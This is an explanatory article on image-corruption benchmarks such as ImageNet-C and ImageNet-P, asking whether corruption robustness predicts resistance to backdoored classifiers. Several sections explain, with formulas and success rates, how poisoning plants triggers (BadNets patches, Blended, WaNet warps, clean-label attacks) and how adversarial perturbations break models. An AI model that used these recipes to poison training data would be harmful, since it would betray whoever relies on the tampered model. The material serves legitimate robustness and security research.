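# Image-corruption benchmarks and what they say about resistance to backdoored neural networks

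## Corruptions, attacks and backdoors: what each one tests

Image-corruption benchmarks are sets of deliberately degraded photographs used to measure how well an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) copes with noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best known of these, ImageNet-C. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a classifier during training. It makes the classifier give the attacker's answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. Because a trigger is also an alteration of an image, making a classifier more resistant to noise and fog might also make it more resistant to backdoors. Few studies have measured both kinds of resistance on the same model, so most of the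 evidence either way is indirect.

### Three ways to mislead a classifier

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, computes a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The computation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs through labelled images and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the labels. The developer then tests the model on images not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, or P[f(x) = y], where f is the classifier, x an image and y the correct label.

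A model with high accuracy on clean images can still fail on altered ones, even when the alteration is unintentional. Low light produces Gaussian noise, a moving camera produces motion blur, and JPEG compression leaves artefacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich call such degradations common corruptions, and ImageNet-C simulates 15 of them.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes in order to break one particular model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) contains a cheap recipe. Work out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss J, then move every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

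η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the change added to the image. An imperceptible change of this kind altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave to a photograph. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attacker needs the model, or a good substitute for it, but does not interfere with its training.

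A trigger has its full effect only on a model that somebody has tampered with. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector misread 90.3% of the stop signs with the square in this way. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The square reduced the average accuracy of a detector trained without the backdoor only from 90.0% to 82.0%.

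Each of these alterations has its own measure.

| Measure | What it computes | Who picks the change | A safe model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | the average, over corruptions c in a set C, of P[f(c(x)) = y] | the benchmark's designers, without reference to the model | high |
| Adversarial robustness | P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ < b] | an attacker, after training, for this model and this image | high |
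| Attack success rate (ASR) | P[f(T(x)) = k], over images whose correct label is not k | an attacker, who also plants it in the training | low |

In the table, b is a small limit on the size of the change δ, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and k is the attacker's target class. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum over δ outside the probability in their adversarial measure, which, taken literally, means a single δ for the whole test set. The table allows a different δ for each image because attackers normally compute a new one each time.

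Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness as how rarely a model's prediction changes when an image changes slightly. This measure does not depend on the correct label, so a trojaned model that predicts k for a triggered image and for every slightly changed version of it would count as perfectly stable.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) relates average-case and worst-case robustness through the error set, which is all the images a model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside that set. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any image in the set lies within a short distance of the original image. This framework also extends to backdoors, since planting one adds the triggered images to the error set. Random noise or fog will hardly ever turn an ordinary image into a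 triggered one.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning the training set. The attacker copies randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the target label and adds them to the data. Training then proceeds largely as usual. Because the trigger always appears with the target label, predicting that label whenever the trigger is present lowers the loss, so the network learns to do it. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, and 10% was enough to plant the backdoor in the digit network.

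Testing on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger. On clean digits, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, which was 99.5% accurate. When the trigger was present, they gave at least 99.91% of digits the attacker's label.

The attacker in that work does the training, either as a hired contractor or as the supplier of a ready-made model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, an insider who can add a few images to the training data but knows nothing about the model. With a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 such images in a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 raised the attack success rate above 90%. A robust training method can help the victim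 against the insider, but it is no use against a malicious trainer unless the victim retrains the model.

### Kinds of trigger, kinds of label

The BadNets trigger is a patch, which overwrites one part of the image:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here t is the pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a 3×3 checkerboard as the trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The trigger therefore covered 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a photograph.

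Chen and colleagues introduced what later papers call the Blended attack, which mixes a pattern into the entire image:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

The blend ratio α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight in the blended image. At α = 0.2, an image pixel of value 100 under a trigger pixel of value 200 becomes 120. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random pixels, and 115 poisoned images brought the attack success rate above 80%. The success rate rose with α, so an attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training data, where someone might notice it, and use a stronger version when attacking the trained model.

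*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly along a smooth warping field that the attacker fixes in advance, instead of adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and then showed them a mixture of clean and triggered pictures. The participants misjudged 28% of the pictures, compared with at most 7.7% for the older triggers.

Researchers distinguish patch triggers (BadNets) from whole-image triggers (Blended, WaNet). In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, then included all three attacks in their own experiments. Most of the reviewed papers had relied on simple, visible patches, so a claim that a method "resists backdoors" is often based on narrower evidence than the wording suggests.

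An attacker who alters training images can separately choose whether to change their labels. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker changes both, so a picture of a frog might appear in the training set labelled "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily this can be detected. They trained a standard classifier on only 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

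In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that really show birds and leaves their correct labels in place. Adding the trigger alone works poorly. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues found only one class in which the attack success rate passed 50%, because a network that can already recognise the bird gains little from the trigger. They therefore made the bird hard to recognise before adding the trigger, for instance with an adversarial perturbation computed on a separate model, so that the network came to rely on the trigger.

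### An invented example

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and a backdoored model classifies 9,400 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 94%, the same as that of a model without a backdoor. A tester then adds the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class, and the model assigns 8,910 of them to the target class. The attack success rate is 8,910 / 9,000, or 99%. These numbers are made up, but high clean accuracy combined with a high attack success rate is typical of a successful attack.

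The 1,000 images of the target class are excluded because assigning them to the target is correct. Turner and colleagues define the rate this way, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), calculates it over all test images. The choice makes little difference when the rate is 99%, but a large one when it is near zero. Suppose a model without a backdoor has 94% accuracy, its errors are spread evenly over the classes, and the trigger has no effect on it. It assigns 60 of the 9,000 other images to the target by mistake, a rate of 0.67%. Including the target class, with its 940 correct answers, raises the rate to 10%. So when a paper reports 10% after applying a defence, the defence may have removed the backdoor entirely or left it working on one image in ten, depending on the formula.

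### Why a benchmark score cannot settle the matter

The designers of a corruption benchmark fix their set C in advance and apply it to every model. An adversarial attacker tailors the change to a particular model, while a backdoor attacker picks T first and then alters the training data until f responds to it. In the formula for attack success rate, f therefore depends on T, whereas nothing in the formula for corruption robustness ties f to c. T is also one specific operation, so even if C contains it, it will barely affect an average over C. Two models could give identical answers on every image in ImageNet-C and have attack success rates of 0% and 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich list data poisoning as a separate problem from the ones their benchmarks address.

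WaNet shows that a model can classify randomly distorted images well and still contain a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran found that a plain version of their attack taught the network stray pixel artefacts instead of the warp, and a standard defence caught it. So, in addition to the 10% or so of training images that carried the chosen warp and the target label, they gave another 20% randomly altered versions of the warp and kept their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 the resulting model scored 94.15% on clean images and 93.55% on randomly warped ones, while the chosen warp produced the target label 99.55% of the time. Elastic distortion is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and a model like this might well do respectably on it. The 93.55% was measured on warps much like those in training, so it isn't evidence of robustness to noise or fog. Still, training on random distortions, which looks like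 ordinary robust training, made the backdoor more precise.

Worst-case robustness has a closer logical connection to triggers. If a model classifies an image correctly under every change within the budget b, a trigger whose change fits within b cannot work on that image. Triggers often exceed the budget, however. Gao and colleagues use a common form of it, in which they cap the change to each pixel at 4 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A black-and-white checkerboard can change a pixel by the full 255, and even a blend at α = 0.1 can change it by about 25.

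Gu and colleagues had a more general reason for doubt. Neural networks are designed to recognise properties of an input and treat that input specially, so they expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, which they regarded as bugs in models that nobody had tampered with.

### Three questions in one

"Does robustness carry over?" can mean at least three things. One is whether robust training stops a model from learning the backdoor. Experimenters can test this directly by training on the same poisoned data with and without the method, then comparing attack success rates, ideally at similar clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues did this for adversarial training (training on worst-case altered images) and found that the answer varied with the type of trigger and alteration. Mathematical guarantees can also help answer the question when they limit what a given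 amount of poison can do.

Another question is whether corruption disables or exposes a backdoor that is already in a model. Testing this requires a trojaned model and a set of triggered images to blur, compress or cover in noise. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) reports such tests on models backdoored by five attacks. The models were about equally robust to different corruptions of clean images, but their robustness to the same corruptions varied widely on triggered images, and this variation can reveal a trigger. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) includes cases in which the attack success rate was higher on corrupted images than on uncorrupted ones. These tests cannot show whether a more robust model would have avoided the backdoor, because the model had learned it before the test began.

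Readers of benchmark tables will most likely want to know whether models with better scores have lower attack success rates. Answering this requires a range of models that have corruption scores and have all been poisoned in the same way, because an unpoisoned model has no backdoor to measure. Even then, a correlation could come from something else, such as model size or the amount of training data. The backdoor literature contains little of the data needed. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and that only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class photograph collection behind ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10 also has a corrupted version, so more backdoor papers could report corruption scores than currently do. Large image-text models offer another way to study the question, since researchers have praised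 them for coping with unfamiliar images and have also deliberately poisoned them.

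## How ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P work

ImageNet-C is a set of altered photographs and a formula for scoring a classifier's mistakes on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich altered ImageNet's validation images, which developers keep out of training, with 15 programs that each imitate one kind of degradation. Anyone with a finished classifier can run the test. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of images that change slightly from frame to frame, and measures how steady a classifier's predictions are across them.

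### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The corruptions belong to four families. The percentages below are error rates, averaged over severity levels, for AlexNet, a 2012 network that the benchmark uses as its baseline.

| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6%), shot (89.4%), impulse (92.3%) | speckle noise (84.5%) |
| Blur | defocus (82.0%), frosted glass (82.6%), motion (78.6%), zoom (79.8%) | Gaussian blur (78.7%) |
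| Weather | snow (86.7%), frost (82.7%), fog (81.9%), brightness (56.5%) | spatter (71.8%) |
| Digital | contrast (85.3%), elastic (64.6%), pixelation (71.8%), JPEG (60.7%) | saturation (65.8%) |

Shot noise is grain caused by light arriving in discrete particles. Impulse noise adds coloured specks like those caused by bit errors. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, and the elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture.

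Each corruption is applied at five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to severe, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Where possible, the programs add random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the results as lightly compressed JPEG files. They also made smaller versions for quicker experiments, including CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C.

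The benchmarks are meant to test a classifier on degradations that were absent from its training, since people cope well with photo filters they have never seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions in their first draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). In the 2019 version, they only discourage it and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply the four extra corruptions so that researchers can tune a method without using the test set.

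In an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, much of a model's apparent robustness to noise was familiarity with one exact kind of noise. The experimenters trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on images with added Gaussian noise. This raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% when they applied ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise directly to the test images, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files, where light JPEG compression follows the noise. At the highest severity, the noise-trained model classified 57% of the images correctly without the compression and 10% with it, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

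### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) adds up the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total on the same images:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

mCE = (1/15) · Σ_c CE(c)

Researchers usually give both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better. Some corruptions are harder than others; fog, for example, usually obscures an object more than a change of brightness does. Dividing by AlexNet's results puts them on a common scale, so an mCE of 76.7 does not mean that a model gets 76.7% of images wrong.

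A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on every kind of image, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score that counts only the rise in error over clean images:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. With invented error rates for a single corruption, the two scores can point in opposite directions:

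| | Clean error | Error at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | Sum of rises | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 32% | 38, 47, 56, 65, 74 | 280 | 120 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 19% | 28, 38, 49, 60, 70 | 245 | 150 | 70% | 100% |

Model A's corruption error is 280 / 350, or 80%. Subtracting its clean error of 32 from each of the five numbers leaves 6, 15, 24, 33 and 42, which add up to 120, so its relative corruption error is 120 / 150, also 80%. Model B makes fewer mistakes than model A at every severity, so its corruption error is lower, at 70%. But its clean error is much lower than A's and its error increases more under corruption, so its relative corruption error is higher, at 100%. If the other 14 corruptions behaved the same way, replacing A with B would improve the mCE by 10 points and worsen the relative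 mCE by 20.

### What the first results showed

Something similar happened between 2012 and the arrival of ResNet, which became the standard family of networks. The scores below come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The last column is the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, where lower is again better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
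|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

ResNet-50 lowered the mCE to 76.7, but its relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that gains in clean accuracy explained most of the improvement up to that point, and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed.

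This can be checked in ordinary percentages by multiplying each of ResNet-50's published corruption errors by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%. The losses are 35 and 37 points, which fits "barely changed". But AlexNet kept 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 51%. A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, so the conclusion about the ResNets depends partly on measuring the loss in points, as relative mCE does, rather than as a proportion of clean accuracy.

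ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105.0 also depends on two corruptions, JPEG compression and elastic distortion. These raise AlexNet's error by only 17 and 21 points, and dividing by such small numbers gives ResNet-50 large relative corruption errors of 132 and 146. Without these two corruptions, its relative mCE would be just under 100, so 105.0 does not show a real decline.

Clean accuracy explains less of the difference between the later networks in the table. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE, and ResNeXt-101 improved on both mCE (62.2) and relative mCE (80.1). Hendrycks and Dietterich credited larger size and designs that combine more features inside the network. CondenseNet, a compact design, had an mCE of 80.8, somewhat worse than larger networks of similar accuracy.

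"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" also reports attempts to improve ResNet-50. Evening out the contrast of the images before classification reduced the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. A noise-removal filter raised it to 82.1, probably because it smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. The filter might have appeared to help if it had been tested only on noisy images.

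Data augmentation, training on randomly altered or mixed copies of the images, had a larger effect. Adding copies of the training images repainted in other visual styles reduced the mCE to 69.3. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) blended several randomly altered copies of each image and penalised the network for giving different predictions on different blends. This reduced their ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. The ResNet-50 in the original benchmark had the same clean error as their baseline, 23.9%, but an mCE of 76.7. Two ordinary versions of one network can therefore differ by about four points, so a small gap between papers means little. The leaderboard in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of the notes that accompany the benchmark's code, includes a warning about this baseline.

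### Counting changed predictions

ImageNet-P covers ten kinds of slight change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. Each sequence starts from a validation image and has more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before it, for instance by sliding the picture one pixel to the left.

The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier predicts different classes. For m sequences of n frames made with perturbation p,

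FP(p) = 1 / (m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

where i runs over the sequences, j runs from 2 to n, and 1[...] equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they agree. Noisy frames do not follow from one another, so for the two noise types the formula compares each frame with the clean first image instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging the flip rates over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate (mFR):

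mFR = (1/10) · Σ_p FP(p) / FP_AlexNet(p)

ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on scaling sequences. In a sequence of 31 frames, its predicted class changes nearly five times while the object changes only slightly in size. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability of 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that a perturbation does not have to be adversarial to fool a classifier. Another score, the mean top-5 distance, applies the same idea to the network's five highest-ranked classes.

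Steadiness and corruption robustness are separate properties. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate. A steadier network can also be less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks, cut the flip probability from 4.3% to 2.2% but raised clean error from 5.4% to 17.3%. Error on CIFAR-10-C fell only slightly, from 29.0% to 27.2%.

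### Adversarial Logit Pairing: a broken defence with a side benefit

One of the 2019 results is an early case of one kind of robustness carrying over to another. It concerns a defence that had already failed at its original purpose. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on pairs of images, one clean and one with an adversarial perturbation. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Besides the usual loss, the training minimised the distance between the logits for the two images:

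L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*))

Here δ* is the adversarial perturbation, f gives the logits, D measures the distance between them, and λ weights that distance. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under an attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for standard adversarial training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released models with projected gradient descent, which repeats a small harmful step many times while keeping the total change within a limit. The original evaluation code took 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 greatly reduced accuracy, and with up to 1,000 steps accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their own numbers came from other, unreleased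 models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, that adversarial logit pairing may give some protection, though much less than first claimed.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used Tiny ImageNet-P to test a public ResNet-50 that had been fine-tuned with this method on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its mean flip probability was 41% lower than before, and its mean top-5 distance was 40% lower. It improved on noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations, none of which the defence was designed for.

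The gain probably comes from the extra term in the loss, which trains the network to give similar outputs for similar images, as ImageNet-P measures. The term can do this without stopping a determined attacker. The result comes from one model on small images, and the gain is in steadiness rather than accuracy. Still, it shows that how well a defence works against attackers is a poor predictor of its effect on ordinary image changes, and its effect on ordinary changes may be an equally poor predictor of how well it works against attackers.

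### Choices built into the scores

The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world. An average can also improve while performance on one corruption falls sharply. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model did better overall than an ordinary one but correctly classified only 55.3% of the images with the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model.

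A single operation, such as a trigger, can move the average only a little. Suppose a model's error on fog at one severity, which is one of the 75 test conditions, jumped from 50% to 100%. AlexNet's five fog errors add up to about 410, so the fog corruption error would rise by about 12 points and the mCE by only 0.8, less than the gap between the two ordinary ResNet-50s.

The choice of AlexNet as the baseline affects the weight each corruption gets, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do. One percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness, where AlexNet does comparatively well, but only 1.1 for impulse noise. A different baseline would change these weights and could reorder models whose scores are close.

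Researchers have not applied the formula uniformly. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers had processed ImageNet-C slightly differently, and reports a plain average error alongside the mCE. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats corruptions computed on the fly and those in the released files as separate tests, because the released files are compressed. For CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the error rates without normalizing by AlexNet's. A score of 27% there means that the model misclassified 27% of the images, so it is not comparable to an mCE.

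CIFAR-10-C matters here because so much backdoor research uses CIFAR-10. In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that results on 32×32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. A study that measured both CIFAR-10-C error and attack success rate would be useful, but its results might not apply well to full-sized photographs.

All of the corruptions are synthetic. The fog, for example, comes from a fractal algorithm that draws cloud-like patterns. Synthetic corruptions let researchers control the severity and know the correct label, but they are somewhat less realistic. Later benchmarks tested whether gains on them extend to naturally different photographs. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5 on the grounds that it alters the images too drastically.

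### How general are "general robustness gains"?

Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that progress on ImageNet-C should indicate "general robustness gains", because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. The argument depends on the rule against training on them, since a model that does well on 15 unfamiliar corruptions will probably handle another.

AugMix gives this some support. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every augmentation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no blur or noise. Their ResNet-50 still improved on all 15 corruptions, and its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P fell from 57.2 to 37.4. Other methods had narrower effects. When Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a network to give the same output for an image with and without uniform noise, its predictions became very slightly steadier, but its mCE got worse at every setting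 they tried.

A network can score well on ImageNet-C and still fail under adversarial attack. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks trained on about a billion Instagram images with unreliable labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. For the same architecture, the extra data reduced the mCE from 66.6 to 51.7. The largest model reached an mCE of 45.7 and a relative mCE of 61.8, the best results at the time. The smallest of these networks also seemed more robust to adversarial attacks. It kept 34.4% accuracy under a 10-step attack, while the same architecture trained only on ImageNet fell to zero. However, a 50-step attack reduced the smallest network's accuracy to 0.1%.

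These networks handled corruptions far better than before but remained almost defenceless against a patient attacker. As with Adversarial Logit Pairing, results from a weak attack were misleading, but the benefit for ordinary image changes was real. The gains can therefore fairly be called "general" across many kinds of accidental damage, but the evidence does not show that they extend to deliberate damage.

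Backdoors are even further from what the benchmark tests, because it assumes unpoisoned data. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained their networks on clean ImageNet images, and the test images contain no triggers. The protocol also lets researchers add any training sets to ImageNet, and Orhan's results show how much a huge collection from the web can help. However, the weaker kind of attacker that Chen and colleagues studied could poison such a collection. If someone had poisoned the Instagram images, the mCE of 45.7 could easily have been the same.

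## Later benchmarks, and how much of robustness is clean accuracy

A model can score well on ImageNet-C because its training images resemble the test corruptions, or because it is more accurate on all images, even if it isn't especially good at handling unfamiliar ones. Most of the benchmarks that followed ImageNet-C address one of these possibilities. Their results also show how closely corruption robustness follows clean accuracy.

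### How AugMix and PixMix alter training images

AugMix, the data augmentation method that lowered ResNet-50's mCE by about 12 points, builds new training images from simple operations such as rotating, shifting or recolouring. It sends an image through three short chains of randomly chosen operations, blends the three results, and blends that mixture with the original:

x' = m·x + (1 − m) · Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(x)

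Here cᵢ is the i-th chain, the random weights wᵢ add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending in the original keeps the object recognisable even when a chain distorts it badly. The method makes two such images, x' and x'', for every original, and training minimises

L(p(x), y) + λ · JS(p(x), p(x'), p(x''))

where p gives the predicted probabilities and L is the usual loss. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The second term doesn't use the label, so it rewards a network for being consistent whether or not it is right.

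Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues introduced PixMix in 2021. It mixes training images with pictures from outside the dataset, mostly fractals but also images generated to activate particular parts of a trained network. Over a few random rounds, PixMix adds such a picture to the training image or multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and keeps the original label. The researchers reasoned that fractals contain complex structure that plain noise lacks.

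The PixMix paper tested five properties: accuracy on corrupted images, consistency of predictions when an image changes slightly, resistance to adversarial attack, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and detection of anomalous inputs. PixMix improved on ordinary training in all five. The paper's title says that the method "comprehensively" improves safety measures, but the paper did not test resistance to backdoors.

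### When training images resemble the test

Hendrycks and colleagues had kept the test corruptions out of AugMix's operations, and their network still improved on all 15. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offered an explanation other than general robustness, which is that augmented images can resemble corrupted ones. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of operation, overlaying altered copies of the image as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped considerably, while colour operations did not help at all. Several shifted copies of a picture, laid on top of one another, look much like a blurred picture, so a method can train a network on something close to motion blur without including motion blur among its operations.

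To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues recorded how an operation t moves an image's features in the last hidden layer of a trained network, averaged over images:

f(t) = E_x[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

They then defined the minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption as the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations:

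MSD = min_a ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖

The formula uses the closest sample rather than the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. A network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic augmentation operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, networks tended to make fewer errors when their training augmentations were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much among ordinary photographs.

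They also built ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), a set of ten new corruptions chosen to lie far from the original 15 in this feature space. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on it than on the original corruptions. Some still beat ordinary training, so part of the gain was general, though how much varied by method. Excluding the test corruptions from training by name is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. A new benchmark doesn't solve the problem permanently, because researchers can develop augmentations that resemble its corruptions too.

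By analogy, an augmentation might interfere only with backdoor triggers that look like it, but Mintun and colleagues did not test this.

### Fog with depth, and objects in other styles

ImageNet-C's corruptions don't account for depth, so its fog doesn't thicken with distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, by Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), corrects this by using an estimate of the depth at each pixel. A program can then blur only what lies outside the camera's focus, or streak near objects more than distant ones to simulate camera movement. The corruptions are still synthetic, but they follow the geometry of the scene.

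ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues released in 2020, uses no synthetic corruption. It contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, which are a much bigger change than noise or blur. An ordinary ImageNet model in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) classified 74.9% of the standard test images correctly, but only 18.0% of those in ImageNet-R. A model that copes with every corruption in ImageNet-C can still fail on ImageNet-R, because the objects themselves look different even though the images are undamaged.

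### Clean accuracy as a predictor

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* uses two hypothetical models to show why researchers need to separate robustness from accuracy. One classifies 80% of standard test images and 75% of a harder test set correctly, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points on the harder one, compared with 5 for the first. Relative mCE is meant to separate robustness from accuracy by counting lost points, but more accurate models have more points to lose, as the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50 showed.

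Effective robustness replaces that subtraction with a comparison against many other models. The study's testbed contained 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. The experimenters plotted each standard model's accuracy on ordinary images, acc₁, against its accuracy on a shifted test set, acc₂, and fitted a line. (They rescaled both accuracies with ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%.) The line gives a baseline β, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

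ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

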